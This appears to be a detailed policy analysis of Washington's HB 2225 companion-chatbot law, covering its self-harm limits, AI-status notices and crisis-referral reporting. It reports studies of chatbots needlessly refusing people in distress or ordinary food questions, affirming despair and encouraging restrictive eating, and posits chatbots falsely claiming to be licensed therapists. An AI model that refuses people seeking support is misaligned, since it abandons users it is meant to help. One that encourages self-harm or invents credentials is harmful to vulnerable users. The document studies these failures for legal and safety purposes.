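Section 5(2)(c) restricts encouragement and instructions, and a chatbot can talk about eating disorders, self-harm and suicide without giving either. *Controlling Companion Chatbots*, a guide from the law firm Fisher Phillips, wrongly tells businesses that companion chatbots may not discuss "emotionally triggering topics", and lists those three subjects as examples. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, restates the duty accurately.

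The exclusion for video game bots also contradicts the guide. It applies only to a bot that "cannot discuss" self-harm or mental health, so the legislature knew how to describe a chatbot that avoids a subject. That condition would make little sense if every covered chatbot had to avoid the subject too.

California's law offers more support for a ban because it requires operators to report the protocols they use to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Washington's legislature borrowed much from California's law but did not copy that phrase.

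The mistake could affect users, because Fisher Phillips also advises any business with a chatbot to block it from discussing suicide. An operator that followed this advice could still comply with HB 2225 by showing a hotline number, but a user who wanted to talk would get only the number because the operator had misunderstood the law.

### How operators limit replies

The main safeguard is training, in which developers reward a model for replying supportively and for declining to give instructions for self-harm. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on 7,019 prompts paired with human-written responses. The responses decline the harmful request in psychologically informed language, and an example about self-harm also mentions support groups and crisis centres.

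Operators can also give a model standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before each conversation. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than its earlier models did. It largely fixed the problem by changing the system prompt in its own app. A start-up that builds a companion app on one of these models does not automatically get Anthropic's prompt, so it has to write and test its own.

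An output filter is a separate program that checks a reply and blocks it if it appears to contain instructions or encouragement. It can catch mistakes that training did not prevent. But a filter that checks only the reply can't detect when an ordinary fact has become dangerous because of something the user wrote an hour earlier. To catch such cases, the operator needs a check that covers the whole conversation. OpenAI tests new models by having them continue very long conversations in which older models replied badly, to see whether the new models do better.

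### Tests on suicide and self-harm

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models about 3,250 social media posts, nearly half of them from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Another model judged whether each reply refused to engage with the person and checked it for 29 possible problems, such as ignoring distress, giving false information or affirming a harmful belief.

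Phi-4-mini, a small model, failed to engage with 21–28% of posts, depending on the dataset. The figure was 10–19% for Llama-3.1-8B, 3–7% for GPT-4o-mini and close to zero for most other models. A low refusal rate did not mean good answers, since the judge found at least one problem in 18–64% of replies to the Reddit posts, depending on the model.

The researchers then told the models which suicidal themes or signs of self-harm the posts contained. The models refused less often, but on the Reddit posts the share of flawed replies rose significantly for four of the eight models and did not fall significantly for any. On another dataset, the share of Gemma-3-27B's replies with inaccurate information rose from 14% to 63%. Across the models, such errors included irrelevant or unreliable support services.

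A protocol written with clinicians worked much better. Its instructions were to acknowledge what the person had said, check their immediate safety and help them find support, with more urgency at higher levels of concern. On its own, the protocol significantly reduced flawed replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and reduced refusals in the models that refused most. With both the protocol and the labels, only 2–3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a flagged problem.

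An AI judge produced these figures by scoring single replies, and the 29 problems cover much more than encouraging self-harm or describing how to do it. The protocol also requires some of the qualities that the judge rewards, which may exaggerate the improvement. The result is still useful to operators because they can add such a protocol without retraining a model.

Goel and colleagues also investigated why models refuse people who only want support. They averaged a model's internal activity over harmful requests unrelated to suicide, then subtracted the average over harmless requests. They called the difference a "refusal direction", a pattern of activity associated with refusing. In the two models that refused most, this pattern also predicted which suicidal posts they would refuse.

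When the researchers removed the pattern, explicit refusals almost disappeared, but the share of flawed replies rose in five of six comparisons. For Phi-4-mini, on a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many that drew refusals, the share rose from 45% to 71%. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may therefore also make it turn away people in distress, but removing the refusals does not teach it how to respond well to them.

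The tone of a refusal matters too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares how language models refuse different kinds of requests. Refusals about suicide and self-harm were the most caring, yet about 40% still took a negative stance. A user who already feels ashamed could easily feel reproached by such a reply.

Larger commercial models do better, judging by their developers' tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update cut undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. Outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found 39–52% fewer problematic answers from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. These are relative reductions, so they don't show how many bad answers remain.

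Anthropic's tests include harmless messages, such as questions about suicide prevention research, as well as dangerous and ambiguous ones. The harmless messages are necessary because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the dangerous ones. The company reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely refuse messages needlessly.

### Tests on eating disorders

Models do worse on eating disorders, where a harmful request can look like an ordinary question about food. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) used 11,712 prompts to test three small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each prompt combined a context with a request. A risky context disclosed an eating disorder or gave a misleading reason for asking, and a risky request was for something like a severely restrictive meal plan. The table shows how often each model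 refused completely.

| Context and request | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral context, ordinary request | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Neutral context, risky request | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Risky context, ordinary request | 46% | 94% | 46% |
| Risky context, risky request | 70% | 83% | 97% |

The models' refusals depended more on the context than on the request. Gemma refused 94% of ordinary questions in a risky context, such as whether someone with anorexia could eat butter, but only 2% of requests for severe food restriction when the user had not mentioned an eating disorder. People with eating disorders often don't recognise or disclose them, so this pattern leaves many of them unprotected.

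A clinician on the research team rated 268 of the replies. When the context was neutral but the request was risky, 71% of each model's replies that gave advice were unsafe. Even when the context and request were both neutral, about 30% of the advice from Gemma and Llama was unsafe, compared with 4% of Qwen's.

The clinician rated every complete refusal as safe, but that rating covers only the reply, not whether the user then looked for advice somewhere worse. Refusing less would not have been enough to help these users, because when Qwen answered ordinary questions in a risky context, the clinician rated 91% of its answers unsafe.

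Newer models refuse far less often. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put 97 real questions from an online eating disorder forum to GLM-5.2, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B. They asked each question once by itself and 16 times with different short descriptions of the user. Only 0.04% of replies were refusals. The researchers counted only flat refusals with no real engagement, a narrower definition than Pucci and colleagues used, so the two studies' refusal rates aren't directly comparable.

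An AI judge rated each reply's risk in seven categories, including encouraging disordered behaviour and helping to hide symptoms. It gave two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high, and the safety score is the percentage of the 14 possible points that a reply earned. With a description of the user, GLM averaged 83%, Gemma 80% and Qwen 68%. Without one, the scores were six to eight percentage points lower and high-risk replies were about twice as common. The models scored well on not helping users hide symptoms, but much worse on avoiding unsuitable diet advice and not encouraging disordered behaviour.

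Descriptions that mentioned an eating disorder raised safety scores by 10–14 points. But on the same questions, scores were lower for users with a high body mass index, by about 15 points for GLM and Gemma and 25 for Qwen. The models seem to associate eating disorders with thinness, although people of any weight can have one.

The true results may be worse than these scores suggest. On a sample of replies, the AI judge rated the risk lower than a clinician did in 18% of cases and higher in 7%. The test also used single replies, and safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on.

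### The wording applied

The original bill's phrase "describing self-harm" might have covered a chatbot's answer to a student who asks how ancient Romans viewed suicide, but the enacted text does not. The chatbot can say that a historical figure took his own life, explain why, and discuss how people judged him. It would break the limit only if it described the death in enough practical detail for someone to copy it.

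If a man asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller he can safely take in a day, the correct answer tells him how to avoid injury, and a refusal could leave him guessing. But if he wrote ten minutes earlier that he wanted to die, the same figure could help him hurt himself. The law does not mention the user's purpose, but which precautions are reasonable depends on what the user has already said. After such a message, a good system would withhold the figure, ask whether he is safe and direct him to crisis help. If he had already taken too much, he would need emergency medical help at once.

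If a woman who injures herself says she is not ready to stop, the chatbot can explain how to care for a wound, when to see a doctor and how to get through an urge, because none of this describes how to commit self-harm. Advice on injuring herself less dangerously does describe that, even if it is meant to protect her. Some clinicians discuss this with patients they know well, but the law has no exception for harm reduction. Chatbots can also say too much when giving such advice. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5's replies longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts.

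If a crime writer wants a detective to realise that an apparent suicide was a murder, the chatbot can help with the clues, the family's grief and the detective's reasoning. It can't provide working instructions for self-harm, even in a character's dialogue, because Washington's law has no exception for fiction. The law is less clear about a villain who urges another character to kill himself, because it doesn't say whom the content must encourage, whereas Oregon's refers to encouragement "in the user". The better reading of Washington's law is that the content must encourage a real person, because otherwise the chatbot could not help to write a scene that condemns such cruelty.

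Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot for tips on eating as little as possible. The law mentions eating disorders in the duty to detect but not in the limit on output. A plaintiff could argue that the duty to detect treats eating disorders as a form of self-harm, so "self-harm" should have the same meaning three lines later, in the limit on output. An operator could answer that the legislature added eating disorders only to the duty to detect, and that a dieter does not intend to injure herself. The plaintiff's case is stronger if the teenager has told the chatbot that she has an eating disorder.

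A chatbot can also encourage restrictive eating without giving any tips. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes simulated conversations in which models celebrated avoiding certain meals and presented fasting as beneficial.

The hardest case is a chatbot that agrees with a user's despair without describing a method or urging self-harm. Suppose a user writes that nothing will ever improve, and the chatbot replies that he is probably right. This reply probably falls outside Washington's limit, which concerns encouraging self-harm, because the law defines self-harm as injury. Oregon's law would cover the reply more easily because it includes encouraging suicidal ideation. If the user adds that his family would be better off without him and the chatbot agrees, a court could more easily find encouragement, since the chatbot has endorsed a reason to die. A safer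 reply would take his pain seriously without accepting his conclusion.

### Tight and loose limits

The argument against a tight limit is that people need to talk about suicide and self-harm, and a cautious company will block too much. Under HB 2225, an operator may be sued over a harmful answer, but it faces no penalty for a needless refusal as long as the user gets a referral when one is due. Fisher Phillips' advice to filter out the subject shows how a lawyer might respond to the resulting incentive to refuse.

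The argument against a loose limit is that one answer can contribute to a death, and even a low failure rate affects many people when a chatbot has millions of users. By the earlier estimate, about 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 1% of them received a harmful answer, 13,500 people a week would be affected. Supporters of the original flat duty could add that a company liable only for unreasonable failures has less reason to fix rare ones.

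No test has measured whether a tighter limit prevents deaths. The suicide tests give little support for a limit that only makes models refuse more, because the clinicians' protocol reduced both refusals and flawed replies. The enacted wording allows such a protocol, while the original ban on "describing self-harm" could have discouraged operators from letting a chatbot discuss a user's injuries at all.

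The evidence favours a tighter limit on content about eating disorders. The newest models that Wang and colleagues tested almost never refused to answer and often gave advice that could make an eating disorder worse. Washington's legislature could add eating disorders to section 5(2)(c), with wording that still lets chatbots answer ordinary questions about food.

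## Disclosures to people who seek mental-health or medical advice

HB 2225 does not require operators to give a special warning to users who ask for mental-health or medical advice. Committee drafts in both chambers did, and a news report on the signing wrongly described the warning as part of the new law. The law still requires operators to notify users that the chatbot is an AI and to take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to be human.

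### How the legislature added and dropped the warning

The original bill had no health-advice warning. A House committee added one in January 2026 by adopting Representative Thomas's proposed substitute. If a person was "seeking mental or other medical advice", the substitute required the operator to disclose that the chatbot "is not a health care professional" and that people should not use it for such advice. The Senate committee's substitute contained almost the same sentence.

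The two committees differed on when the health-advice warning was due. The House required it at the beginning of the interaction, every three hours and in each new session, although an operator can't know at the beginning that a user will later seek health advice. The Senate's timetable applied only to the notice that the chatbot is an AI, so the health-advice warning would have been due when the user sought advice.

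| Version | Health-advice warning | AI-status notice | Claims to be human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original House bill | None | Only if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human | No rule |
| House committee, January | Required, with a timetable | Always | Flat ban |
| Senate committee, January | Required, without a timetable | Always | Flat ban |
| Senate floor, 12 February | None | Always | Reasonable measures |
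| House floor, 17 February | None | Always | Reasonable measures |
| Enacted law | None | Always | Reasonable measures |

The Senate dropped the warning on 12 February, when it replaced the text of its own bill with a floor amendment by Senator Lisa Wellman and then passed the bill 38–11, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 5984* (2026). The House dropped it five days later, when it adopted Representative Callan's amendment. Both engrossed bills omit the warning, which the committee versions had placed between the AI-status notice and the timetable for that notice.

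Neither that bill history nor FastDemocracy's *HB 2225* (2026) gives a reason for the change. The same amendments softened the ban on claiming to be human, so the legislature may have wanted to reduce operators' liability. It may also have seen that the warning would be hard to apply, since the drafts did not define "seeking" advice.

### The report that the warning became law

After Governor Ferguson signed the bill, KIRO 7's *Washington governor signs two AI safety bills into law* reported that anyone "seeking mental or medical advice" from a chatbot would get the disclosure. The wording is close to the House committee's draft, which suggests that the article drew on an old summary. The article also gave the bill's number as 225 instead of 2225.

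Earlier coverage, such as the Seattle Times article that Government Technology republished, was correct because both pending bills contained the warning at the time. Someone who had read only that article would have had no reason to doubt KIRO 7's account.

Someone in Washington who asks a companion chatbot about chest pain has no right under HB 2225 to a warning, and can't base a claim on its absence. An operator may choose to show one. But a notice that says only "this service is not a health care professional" would not replace the notice that the chatbot is AI, because it would also be true of a service staffed by human volunteers.

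### The AI-status notice

The enacted law requires a notice that the chatbot is AI at the start of a conversation and then at least every three hours, or at least every hour for known minors and on chatbots directed at minors. In a four-and-a-half-hour conversation, an adult would see the notice at least twice and a minor at least five times. An adult who chats for half an hour each evening would see it once a night.

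In a March report, KNKX described hourly reminders for users in general, without mentioning that the hourly rule was for minors. The House committee's draft had defined knowing a user's age to include any age the operator had inferred, even for advertising. The enacted law has no such definition, so an operator whose advertising system has labelled a user as fifteen might argue that it did not "know" she was a minor. That argument would be hard to win, but the committee's wording would have ruled it out.

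The original bill required the notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Both sides disliked this condition. The trade group CCIA called it subjective and legally ambiguous in its *Written Comments on WA SB 5984* (2026), and Pincus thought it gave unscrupulous operators a loophole. California's law still has the condition, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). A company whose product is called "AI Friend" could therefore argue that it doesn't need the notice in California because nobody would be misled, but it must still show the notice in Washington.

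The law requires the notice to be "clear and conspicuous" but doesn't define the phrase. Section 3 requires the operator to provide a notification at set times, which fits a new message better than a permanent label at the top of the screen. A label would hardly be conspicuous to someone on a voice call who isn't looking at the screen, so the operator should have the chatbot speak the notice.

### Claims to be human

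The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, "including when asked", and from producing any other output that conflicts with the notice. Tobey and colleagues found Washington's rule goes furthest because it protects every user, while several other states apply theirs only to minors.

The rule covers output that conflicts with the notice, so it prohibits more than saying "I am human". Alexis Hiniker, a University of Washington researcher, told The Seattle Times that chatbots offer "personal information" of their own to get users to open up. A chatbot that describes growing up in Spokane and missing its mother contradicts the notice, even if it never says it is human.

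Pincus wanted the legislature to go further and stop chatbots from using "I" and "me" with minors or, preferably, with anyone. He called first-person language their most powerful manipulative technique and said a notice every three hours could not counter it. The legislature did not adopt his proposal. The enacted rule probably allows a chatbot to say "I think you should rest," because the sentence does not assert that a human is speaking.

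Role-play is harder to classify. Suppose a user asks the chatbot to play a ship's doctor in a story, and another character asks the doctor whether he is a man or a machine. The law has no exception for fiction, but a line that the user requested does not deceive her. A reasonable measure would let the chatbot stay in character for the story and break character when the user seems to want a true answer.

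### Three chatbots that give health advice

Suppose a woman tells a companion chatbot that she has stopped sleeping and asks whether it is qualified to help, and it replies that it is a licensed therapist. HB 2225 doesn't mention professional titles, but only a person can hold a therapist's licence, so the reply implies that she is talking to a human. That claim conflicts with the required notice that the chatbot is an AI, and the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent it. If the operator had created a character called "Licensed Therapist" and written the claim into its instructions, it would have no plausible defence. If the model instead generated the claim once despite good precautions, the operator may have complied.

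A second chatbot replies that it is an AI with clinical training. Calling itself an AI repeats the notice, and claiming clinical training doesn't contradict it, since software can learn from clinical material. The woman may reasonably take "clinical training" to mean that some professional body has checked the chatbot's competence, but HB 2225 doesn't prohibit giving that impression. If the chatbot claimed to have spent two years seeing patients on a hospital ward, it would contradict the notice by implying that it is human.

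A third chatbot makes no claim about itself but tells her that she probably has bipolar disorder and should stop taking her antidepressant. If the operator has shown the AI-status notice on time, Sections 3 and 4 do not apply to this advice, however bad it is. Section 5 applies only if the conversation involves suicidal ideation or self-harm. The dropped warning would have covered all three chatbots, because it depended on what the user wanted, not what the chatbot claimed to be, and it was the bill's only protection for the third case. Washington's general law on deceptive business practices could still apply to the second chatbot's claim.

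### Nurses and therapists in Washington law

Another Washington law does restrict professional claims, but only for nursing. Under the law, a "nonhuman entity" may not call itself a nurse, a registered nurse or a nurse practitioner, or use any other words to indicate that it is one, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 2155* (2026). Supporters told the committee that patients increasingly interact with chatbots and deserve to know who or what is advising them. Nobody testified against the bill, which passed the House 87–8 and the Senate 46–2. Ferguson signed it on 9 March, and it took effect on 11 June, according to the Washington State Nurses Association's magazine article *Sorry, AI, you can't call yourself a nurse* (2026).

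A chatbot that introduces itself as "your AI nurse" complies with HB 2225's rule on human claims but breaks the nursing law. Neither law clearly forbids a chatbot from calling itself "your AI therapist". This difference has little justification, because a person in distress is at least as likely to ask a companion chatbot for a therapist's help as for a nurse's.

Washington's older licensing laws also forbid unlicensed people to practise medicine or present themselves as psychologists. A court could try to apply these laws to a company whose chatbot does either, but the legislature wrote them with people in mind. Legislators thought the nursing statute worth changing even though it already forbade unlicensed practice. Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5904* (2025), the Senate's version, made the licensing rule refer to a "human person".

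In January 2026, Representative Kloba proposed a much broader law on AI in therapy. According to the AI-generated summary in BillTrack50's *HB2599* (2026), her bill would have barred AI from communicating with clients as a therapist, making therapeutic decisions independently, writing treatment plans without professional review, or detecting clients' emotions. LegiList's *HB 2599* (2026) records no action after the bill went to the House Health Care & Wellness Committee on 21 January.

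The ban on detecting emotions would have needed careful drafting to avoid conflicting with HB 2225. Section 5 of HB 2225 requires operators to look for signs of suicidal ideation, which is hard to do without judging what a user feels. A therapy app subject to both laws might have been barred from the detection that section 5 requires.

### AI therapy and professional claims in other states

Other states use three main approaches: they reserve therapy for licensed humans, forbid false claims of professional status, or allow mental health chatbots with disclosures. Illinois took the first approach in 2025 with a law that lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative and supplementary work but bars AI from conducting therapy. Nevada's law of the same year focuses on claims and forbids companies from presenting an AI system as capable of providing professional mental or behavioural health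 care.

Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI before a user gains access, when a user returns after more than seven days, and whenever a user asks. Washington instead times its disclosures by the length of a session. Neither state requires the disclosures to cover the limits of the chatbot's advice.

Five more states restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2026, mostly through their power to license mental health professionals, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Maine bars AI from providing therapy or psychotherapy services. Colorado prohibited AI therapy chatbots starting 12 August and limited how human therapists may use AI.

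One version of Colorado's HB 26-1195, a bill on AI in psychotherapy, made a disclosure like Washington's a condition of exemption from its ban. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, the bill exempted self-help, coaching, meditation and wellness tools that do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders and that clearly disclose that they are not a substitute for clinical care. Companies therefore had a reason to give the disclosure, but a product that treated depression would remain prohibited whatever it told its users. This is a sounder use of a disclaimer than the one in Washington's drafts, because the state would not have depended on users to read it.

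California prohibits some claims and has also considered prohibiting AI therapy. Its AB 489 bars developers and deployers of AI systems from stating or implying that a licensed health care professional is providing the output, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. Because the ban covers implied claims, a California regulator could argue that a chatbot that admits to being AI but claims clinical training still suggests that a licensed professional stands behind its advice. A regulator could not make that argument under HB 2225.

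California's SB 903 would also have prevented companies from offering or advertising psychotherapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) lists associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers as the bill's sponsors. These groups know what can go wrong in therapy, but they also represent people and organisations that compete with the chatbots. So (2026) reported in *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* that the bill was still pending in August.

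Tobey and colleagues note that several companion chatbot laws contain their own rules on professional claims. Colorado's covers health care providers, dietitians and attorneys as well as therapists. Including dietitians is useful because people with eating disorders may ask a chatbot for meal plans. Connecticut goes beyond claims and, with narrow exceptions, forbids companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably provide mental health services.

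These rules can be weak if they depend on what the company intended. Under an Iowa Legislature draft written to match the state's chatbot bill, an operator may not "knowingly and intentionally cause or program" its service to make certain claims about mental health care. A company would break this rule by writing "licensed counsellor" into a character's instructions, but if its model often invented the same credential, the company could answer that it never programmed the claim. Washington's "reasonable measures" standard would better prevent invented credentials if the legislature extended it from claims of being human to claims of being a professional.

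### Whether warnings and reminders work

Chatbots rarely include warnings with medical advice by default. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested successive generations of language models on 500 medical questions. The share of answers containing a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The study counted only disclaimers in the answers themselves, so it would have missed a permanent line below the chat box. The dropped warning requirement would therefore have changed what most users see, although the study did not test whether disclaimers make anyone safer.

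People may treat advice differently when they believe it comes from AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical medical advice in two experiments and varied only its supposed source. When participants thought AI was involved, they rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it.

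These experiments support the rule against claiming to be human more than the requirement for periodic reminders. They compared people who believed different things about the source, but someone who has opened a companion app usually knows that she is talking to software. The participants also read about imaginary patients, and may have been more sceptical than they would be with an urgent question of their own. Lower trust is not always safer, because a notice could harm a man with chest pain if it makes him doubt a chatbot's correct advice to call an ambulance.

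The label can also reduce the comfort of a conversation. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but that people felt less heard if they thought a message came from AI. Honest labeling may therefore hurt a lonely person, but that doesn't justify letting her believe that a human is listening, since she might make serious decisions based on that belief.

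Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) made a stronger objection to reminders in an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They argued that people form attachments to chatbots while knowing that they are not human, so they learn nothing new from a reminder. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is a machine and won't judge them or gossip. Reminding isolated users that their companion is not human may worsen the distress that led them to it.

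The first part of this argument is a good reason not to expect much from the three-hourly notice. The claim about harm is less certain because it is inferred from related research, not from a trial of mandatory reminders. Any harm probably depends a good deal on timing and wording. A stock notice that interrupts a user just as she describes wanting to die could feel like a dismissal, while the same fact stated at the start of a conversation probably would not.

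Washington's law requires the notice "at least" every three hours, so an operator can avoid some bad timing by showing it early, during a pause or a lighter part of the conversation, and counting the next three hours from then. The operator can't delay the notice past the deadline, even if the user is in crisis, but can still word it more kindly, for example by saying that the chatbot is an AI and that a person is available at 988.

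### The case for and against the dropped warning

Supporters of the health-advice warning can argue that the AI-status notice doesn't help a person who wants medical help judge the advice she gets. She may know the chatbot is AI and trust it more for that reason, because she assumes it has read every medical textbook. The warning would have given her some information about the quality of the advice, and it would have cost operators little to display. Pincus welcomed it as one of several improvements in the House committee's draft, though he was relying on a summary and had not yet studied the exact wording.

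The main practical objection is that an operator would need another detector to know when a user is "seeking" advice, and health questions are far more common than suicidal statements. The drafts did not distinguish a question about a lump from one about sleeping better before an exam. A company that feared lawsuits would probably show the warning after any mention of the body or mood, and users would soon learn to skip it. They might then also skip the crisis referral if it appeared in the same kind of box.

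The wording was also too absolute. Chatbots would have had to tell people not to use them for medical advice, even when someone asked how to treat a small burn and the chatbot could answer correctly. The maker of a therapy app would have had to warn users against using it for the purpose they had installed it for. A user who took the warning literally might stop describing her symptoms, which would make it harder for the operator to notice that she was at risk.

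Operators might also use the warning as a substitute for better answers. The chatbot that told the woman to stop taking her antidepressant would have complied with the committee drafts by adding one sentence saying it was not a health care professional. The advice would still have endangered her, and she might have followed it despite the warning because it was more specific.

Dropping this warning was therefore a smaller loss than KIRO 7's readers might think. The more serious gap is that HB 2225 does not prohibit a chatbot that discloses that it is AI from claiming professional status. The legislature could close this gap by requiring reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming or implying that it holds a health care licence or has a clinician's training. An operator could test the chatbot's replies for such claims without having to guess which users are seeking advice.

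## Publishing the protocol and the number of referrals

Section 5(3) of HB 2225 gives the public some view of how operators handle crises in private chatbot conversations. An operator must publish the details of its crisis protocol, including the safeguards it uses to detect and respond to suicidal ideation and self-harm. It must also publish the number of "crisis referral notifications" it issued to users in the preceding calendar year. Both must appear on the operator's website and in any mobile or web app that offers the chatbot.

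Section 5(3) doesn't require the disclosure to be "clear and conspicuous", as the AI-status notice must be, so a page in the app's settings menu would probably be enough. The operator doesn't have to file anything with the state, follow a template or let anyone check its referral count.

The original bill also made the number of referrals public, but only on the operator's website. In January 2026 a House committee substitute extended publication of the protocol to the app, but it would have had operators report the number to the attorney general each year instead of publishing it. The attorney general would then have had every operator's number in one place. The House made the number public again on 17 February. Anyone can now read the numbers, but only by visiting each operator's website or app, and the law creates no list of operators.

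### What the count includes

The law doesn't define "crisis referral notification". A banner showing 988 clearly is one. A chatbot's own suggestion to call 988 can also satisfy the duty to refer, but an operator might count only banners because they are easier to log. The better reading includes both, because otherwise a company that refers people only in conversation could publish a count of zero.

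The text calls for the number of notifications, not of people who got them. If a man tells a chatbot every evening for a month that he wishes he were dead, and gets a referral each time, he adds about 30 to the total. Operators may still count differently. If a banner stays on the screen for five messages, one company might log one notification and another five.

It is also unclear whether the count covers only people in Washington. The definition of "user" has no geographical limit, though the definition of "operator" refers to "users in this state". Read literally, section 5(3) covers users everywhere, but an operator could argue that a state legislature normally regulates for its own residents. Washington has a little over 2% of the US population, so for a company with users spread evenly across the country, counting all users would give a total roughly forty times as large as counting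 only those in Washington.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its literal text immediately requires a count for the preceding calendar year, 2026. BakerHostetler's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls it unclear whether operators should include notifications from before the effective date. Washington didn't require anyone to issue or log referrals in 2026, and a company that kept no log can't reconstruct one. But many large operators should have a figure, because California's duty to refer users has applied since 1 January 2026. An operator with a 2026 count would be safer publishing it, and one without should explain when its records begin.

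No agency is likely to settle these questions by regulation. Gluck points out that the law does not authorise rulemaking to clarify the undefined phrase "directed to minors". It does not authorise rulemaking on how to count referrals either. Operators will therefore have to choose a method, and they should publish it beside the number. This would also fit the legislature's stated aim to "support transparency in suicide prevention efforts".

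### How much of the protocol to reveal

Section 5(3) requires "details" but doesn't specify how much detail. If an operator published its list of trigger phrases, or the classifier score that triggers a response, a user could learn how to stop the crisis banner from appearing. Some users would want to, since people in crisis have described safety messages as an interruption.

This risk justifies withholding the phrases and scores, but not much else. A user can already discover many triggers by trial and error. A detector that reads the whole conversation is also harder to evade than a phrase list, even for someone who knows how it works.

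An operator could safely publish the kinds of signs it looks for, whether its detector considers earlier conversations, and what users see after it flags a chat. It should also say whether employees may read the chat, because users need to know that before they decide what to confide. A statement that the company "uses advanced technology to keep users safe" would give none of these details.

California's newer law on children and companion chatbots requires operators that admit children to publish a child safety policy, but only as a "high-level description" (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Washington's law has no such limiting phrase, which suggests that operators under that law must be more specific.

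### What the count measures

The two detectors in the earlier illustration show why the number of referrals is hard to interpret. Each screens 1,000,000 users and finds 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk. If every flagged user gets one referral notice, the less precise detector issues about 11,335 notices and the more precise one about 2,349. The operator using the less precise detector would publish a number almost five times as high without having helped any more people at risk.

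The table adds two more services of the same size, each of which differs from the precise detector in one respect.

| Service | People at risk | Correct notices | Mistaken notices | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise detector | 1,500 | 1,350 | 999 | 2,349 |
| More false alarms | 1,500 | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Twice as many people at risk | 3,000 | 2,700 | 997 | 3,697 |
| Detector that misses half the people at risk | 1,500 | 750 | 999 | 1,749 |

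A higher number of referral notices can therefore mean more distress among users, a more sensitive detector or more false alarms. False alarms have by far the largest effect in this example. Lowering specificity from 99.9% to 99% adds almost 9,000 notices, all of them false alarms, while raising sensitivity from 50% to 90% adds 600 notices that go to people who need help.

Two very different detectors can produce the same published count. A detector that caught only 750 people at risk but wrongly flagged 1,599 others would also issue 2,349 notices. The count would not show that it had missed 600 more people at risk than the precise detector.

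### Figures that would make operators comparable

The simplest addition to the referral count is the total number of users. If ChatGPT sent one notice a week to each of the roughly 1.35 million users estimated to show signs of suicidal planning or intent, it would issue about 70 million a year. A companion app with 50,000 users that issued 10,000 notices would look far safer, even though it issued about two and a half times as many notices per user overall.

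An operator should also publish how many different people received a notice, so that readers can tell a large group in distress from a small group who return often. That number still doesn't show whether the right people were referred. To find out, trained reviewers would have to check a sample of flagged conversations to see how many notices were mistaken, and a sample of unflagged ones to see how many people the detector missed. The unflagged sample has to be large because real cases are rare in it, so a small company might need an outside researcher's help.

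It is harder to measure whether people use the help. An operator can count taps on a link to 988, but a tap doesn't show that anyone spoke to a counsellor, and the count misses people who dial the number on another phone. A follow-up question the next day would give better information, though only from those who answered. Operators should publish these figures only as totals, because a breakdown of a small app's users by age and town could identify someone.

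California considered collecting more revealing data. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often a chatbot brought up suicide. It would also have required regular independent audits. Operators would have had to publish a summary of the findings, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

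Comparing detections with notices would have exposed a company that flagged messages and did nothing. Counting how often a chatbot raised suicide was a worse idea. The count could have revealed a pattern like the one Adam Raine's father alleged, in which ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did. But it would also have included the times a chatbot asked a despairing user whether he was thinking of killing himself, a question clinicians ask. An operator could have lowered its count by making the chatbot avoid the subject.

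A 2026 California bill would have required chatbot operators to report what happened after a flag. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) describes how the chatbot would warn a user after a first credible statement of intent to harm themselves or others. After a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) would have required operators to report every such statement they detected, the length of each pause and any action they took in response. The bill passed the Assembly, but its author cancelled the last scheduled Senate committee hearing in June.

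### The reports in California and Oregon

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator publishes its protocol on its own website. From 1 July 2027 it must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report giving the number of referral notices from the preceding calendar year and its protocols for dealing with suicidal ideation. The statute requires the office, not the operator, to post data from these reports online, including the count, although BakerHostetler describes operators as having to publish the count themselves.

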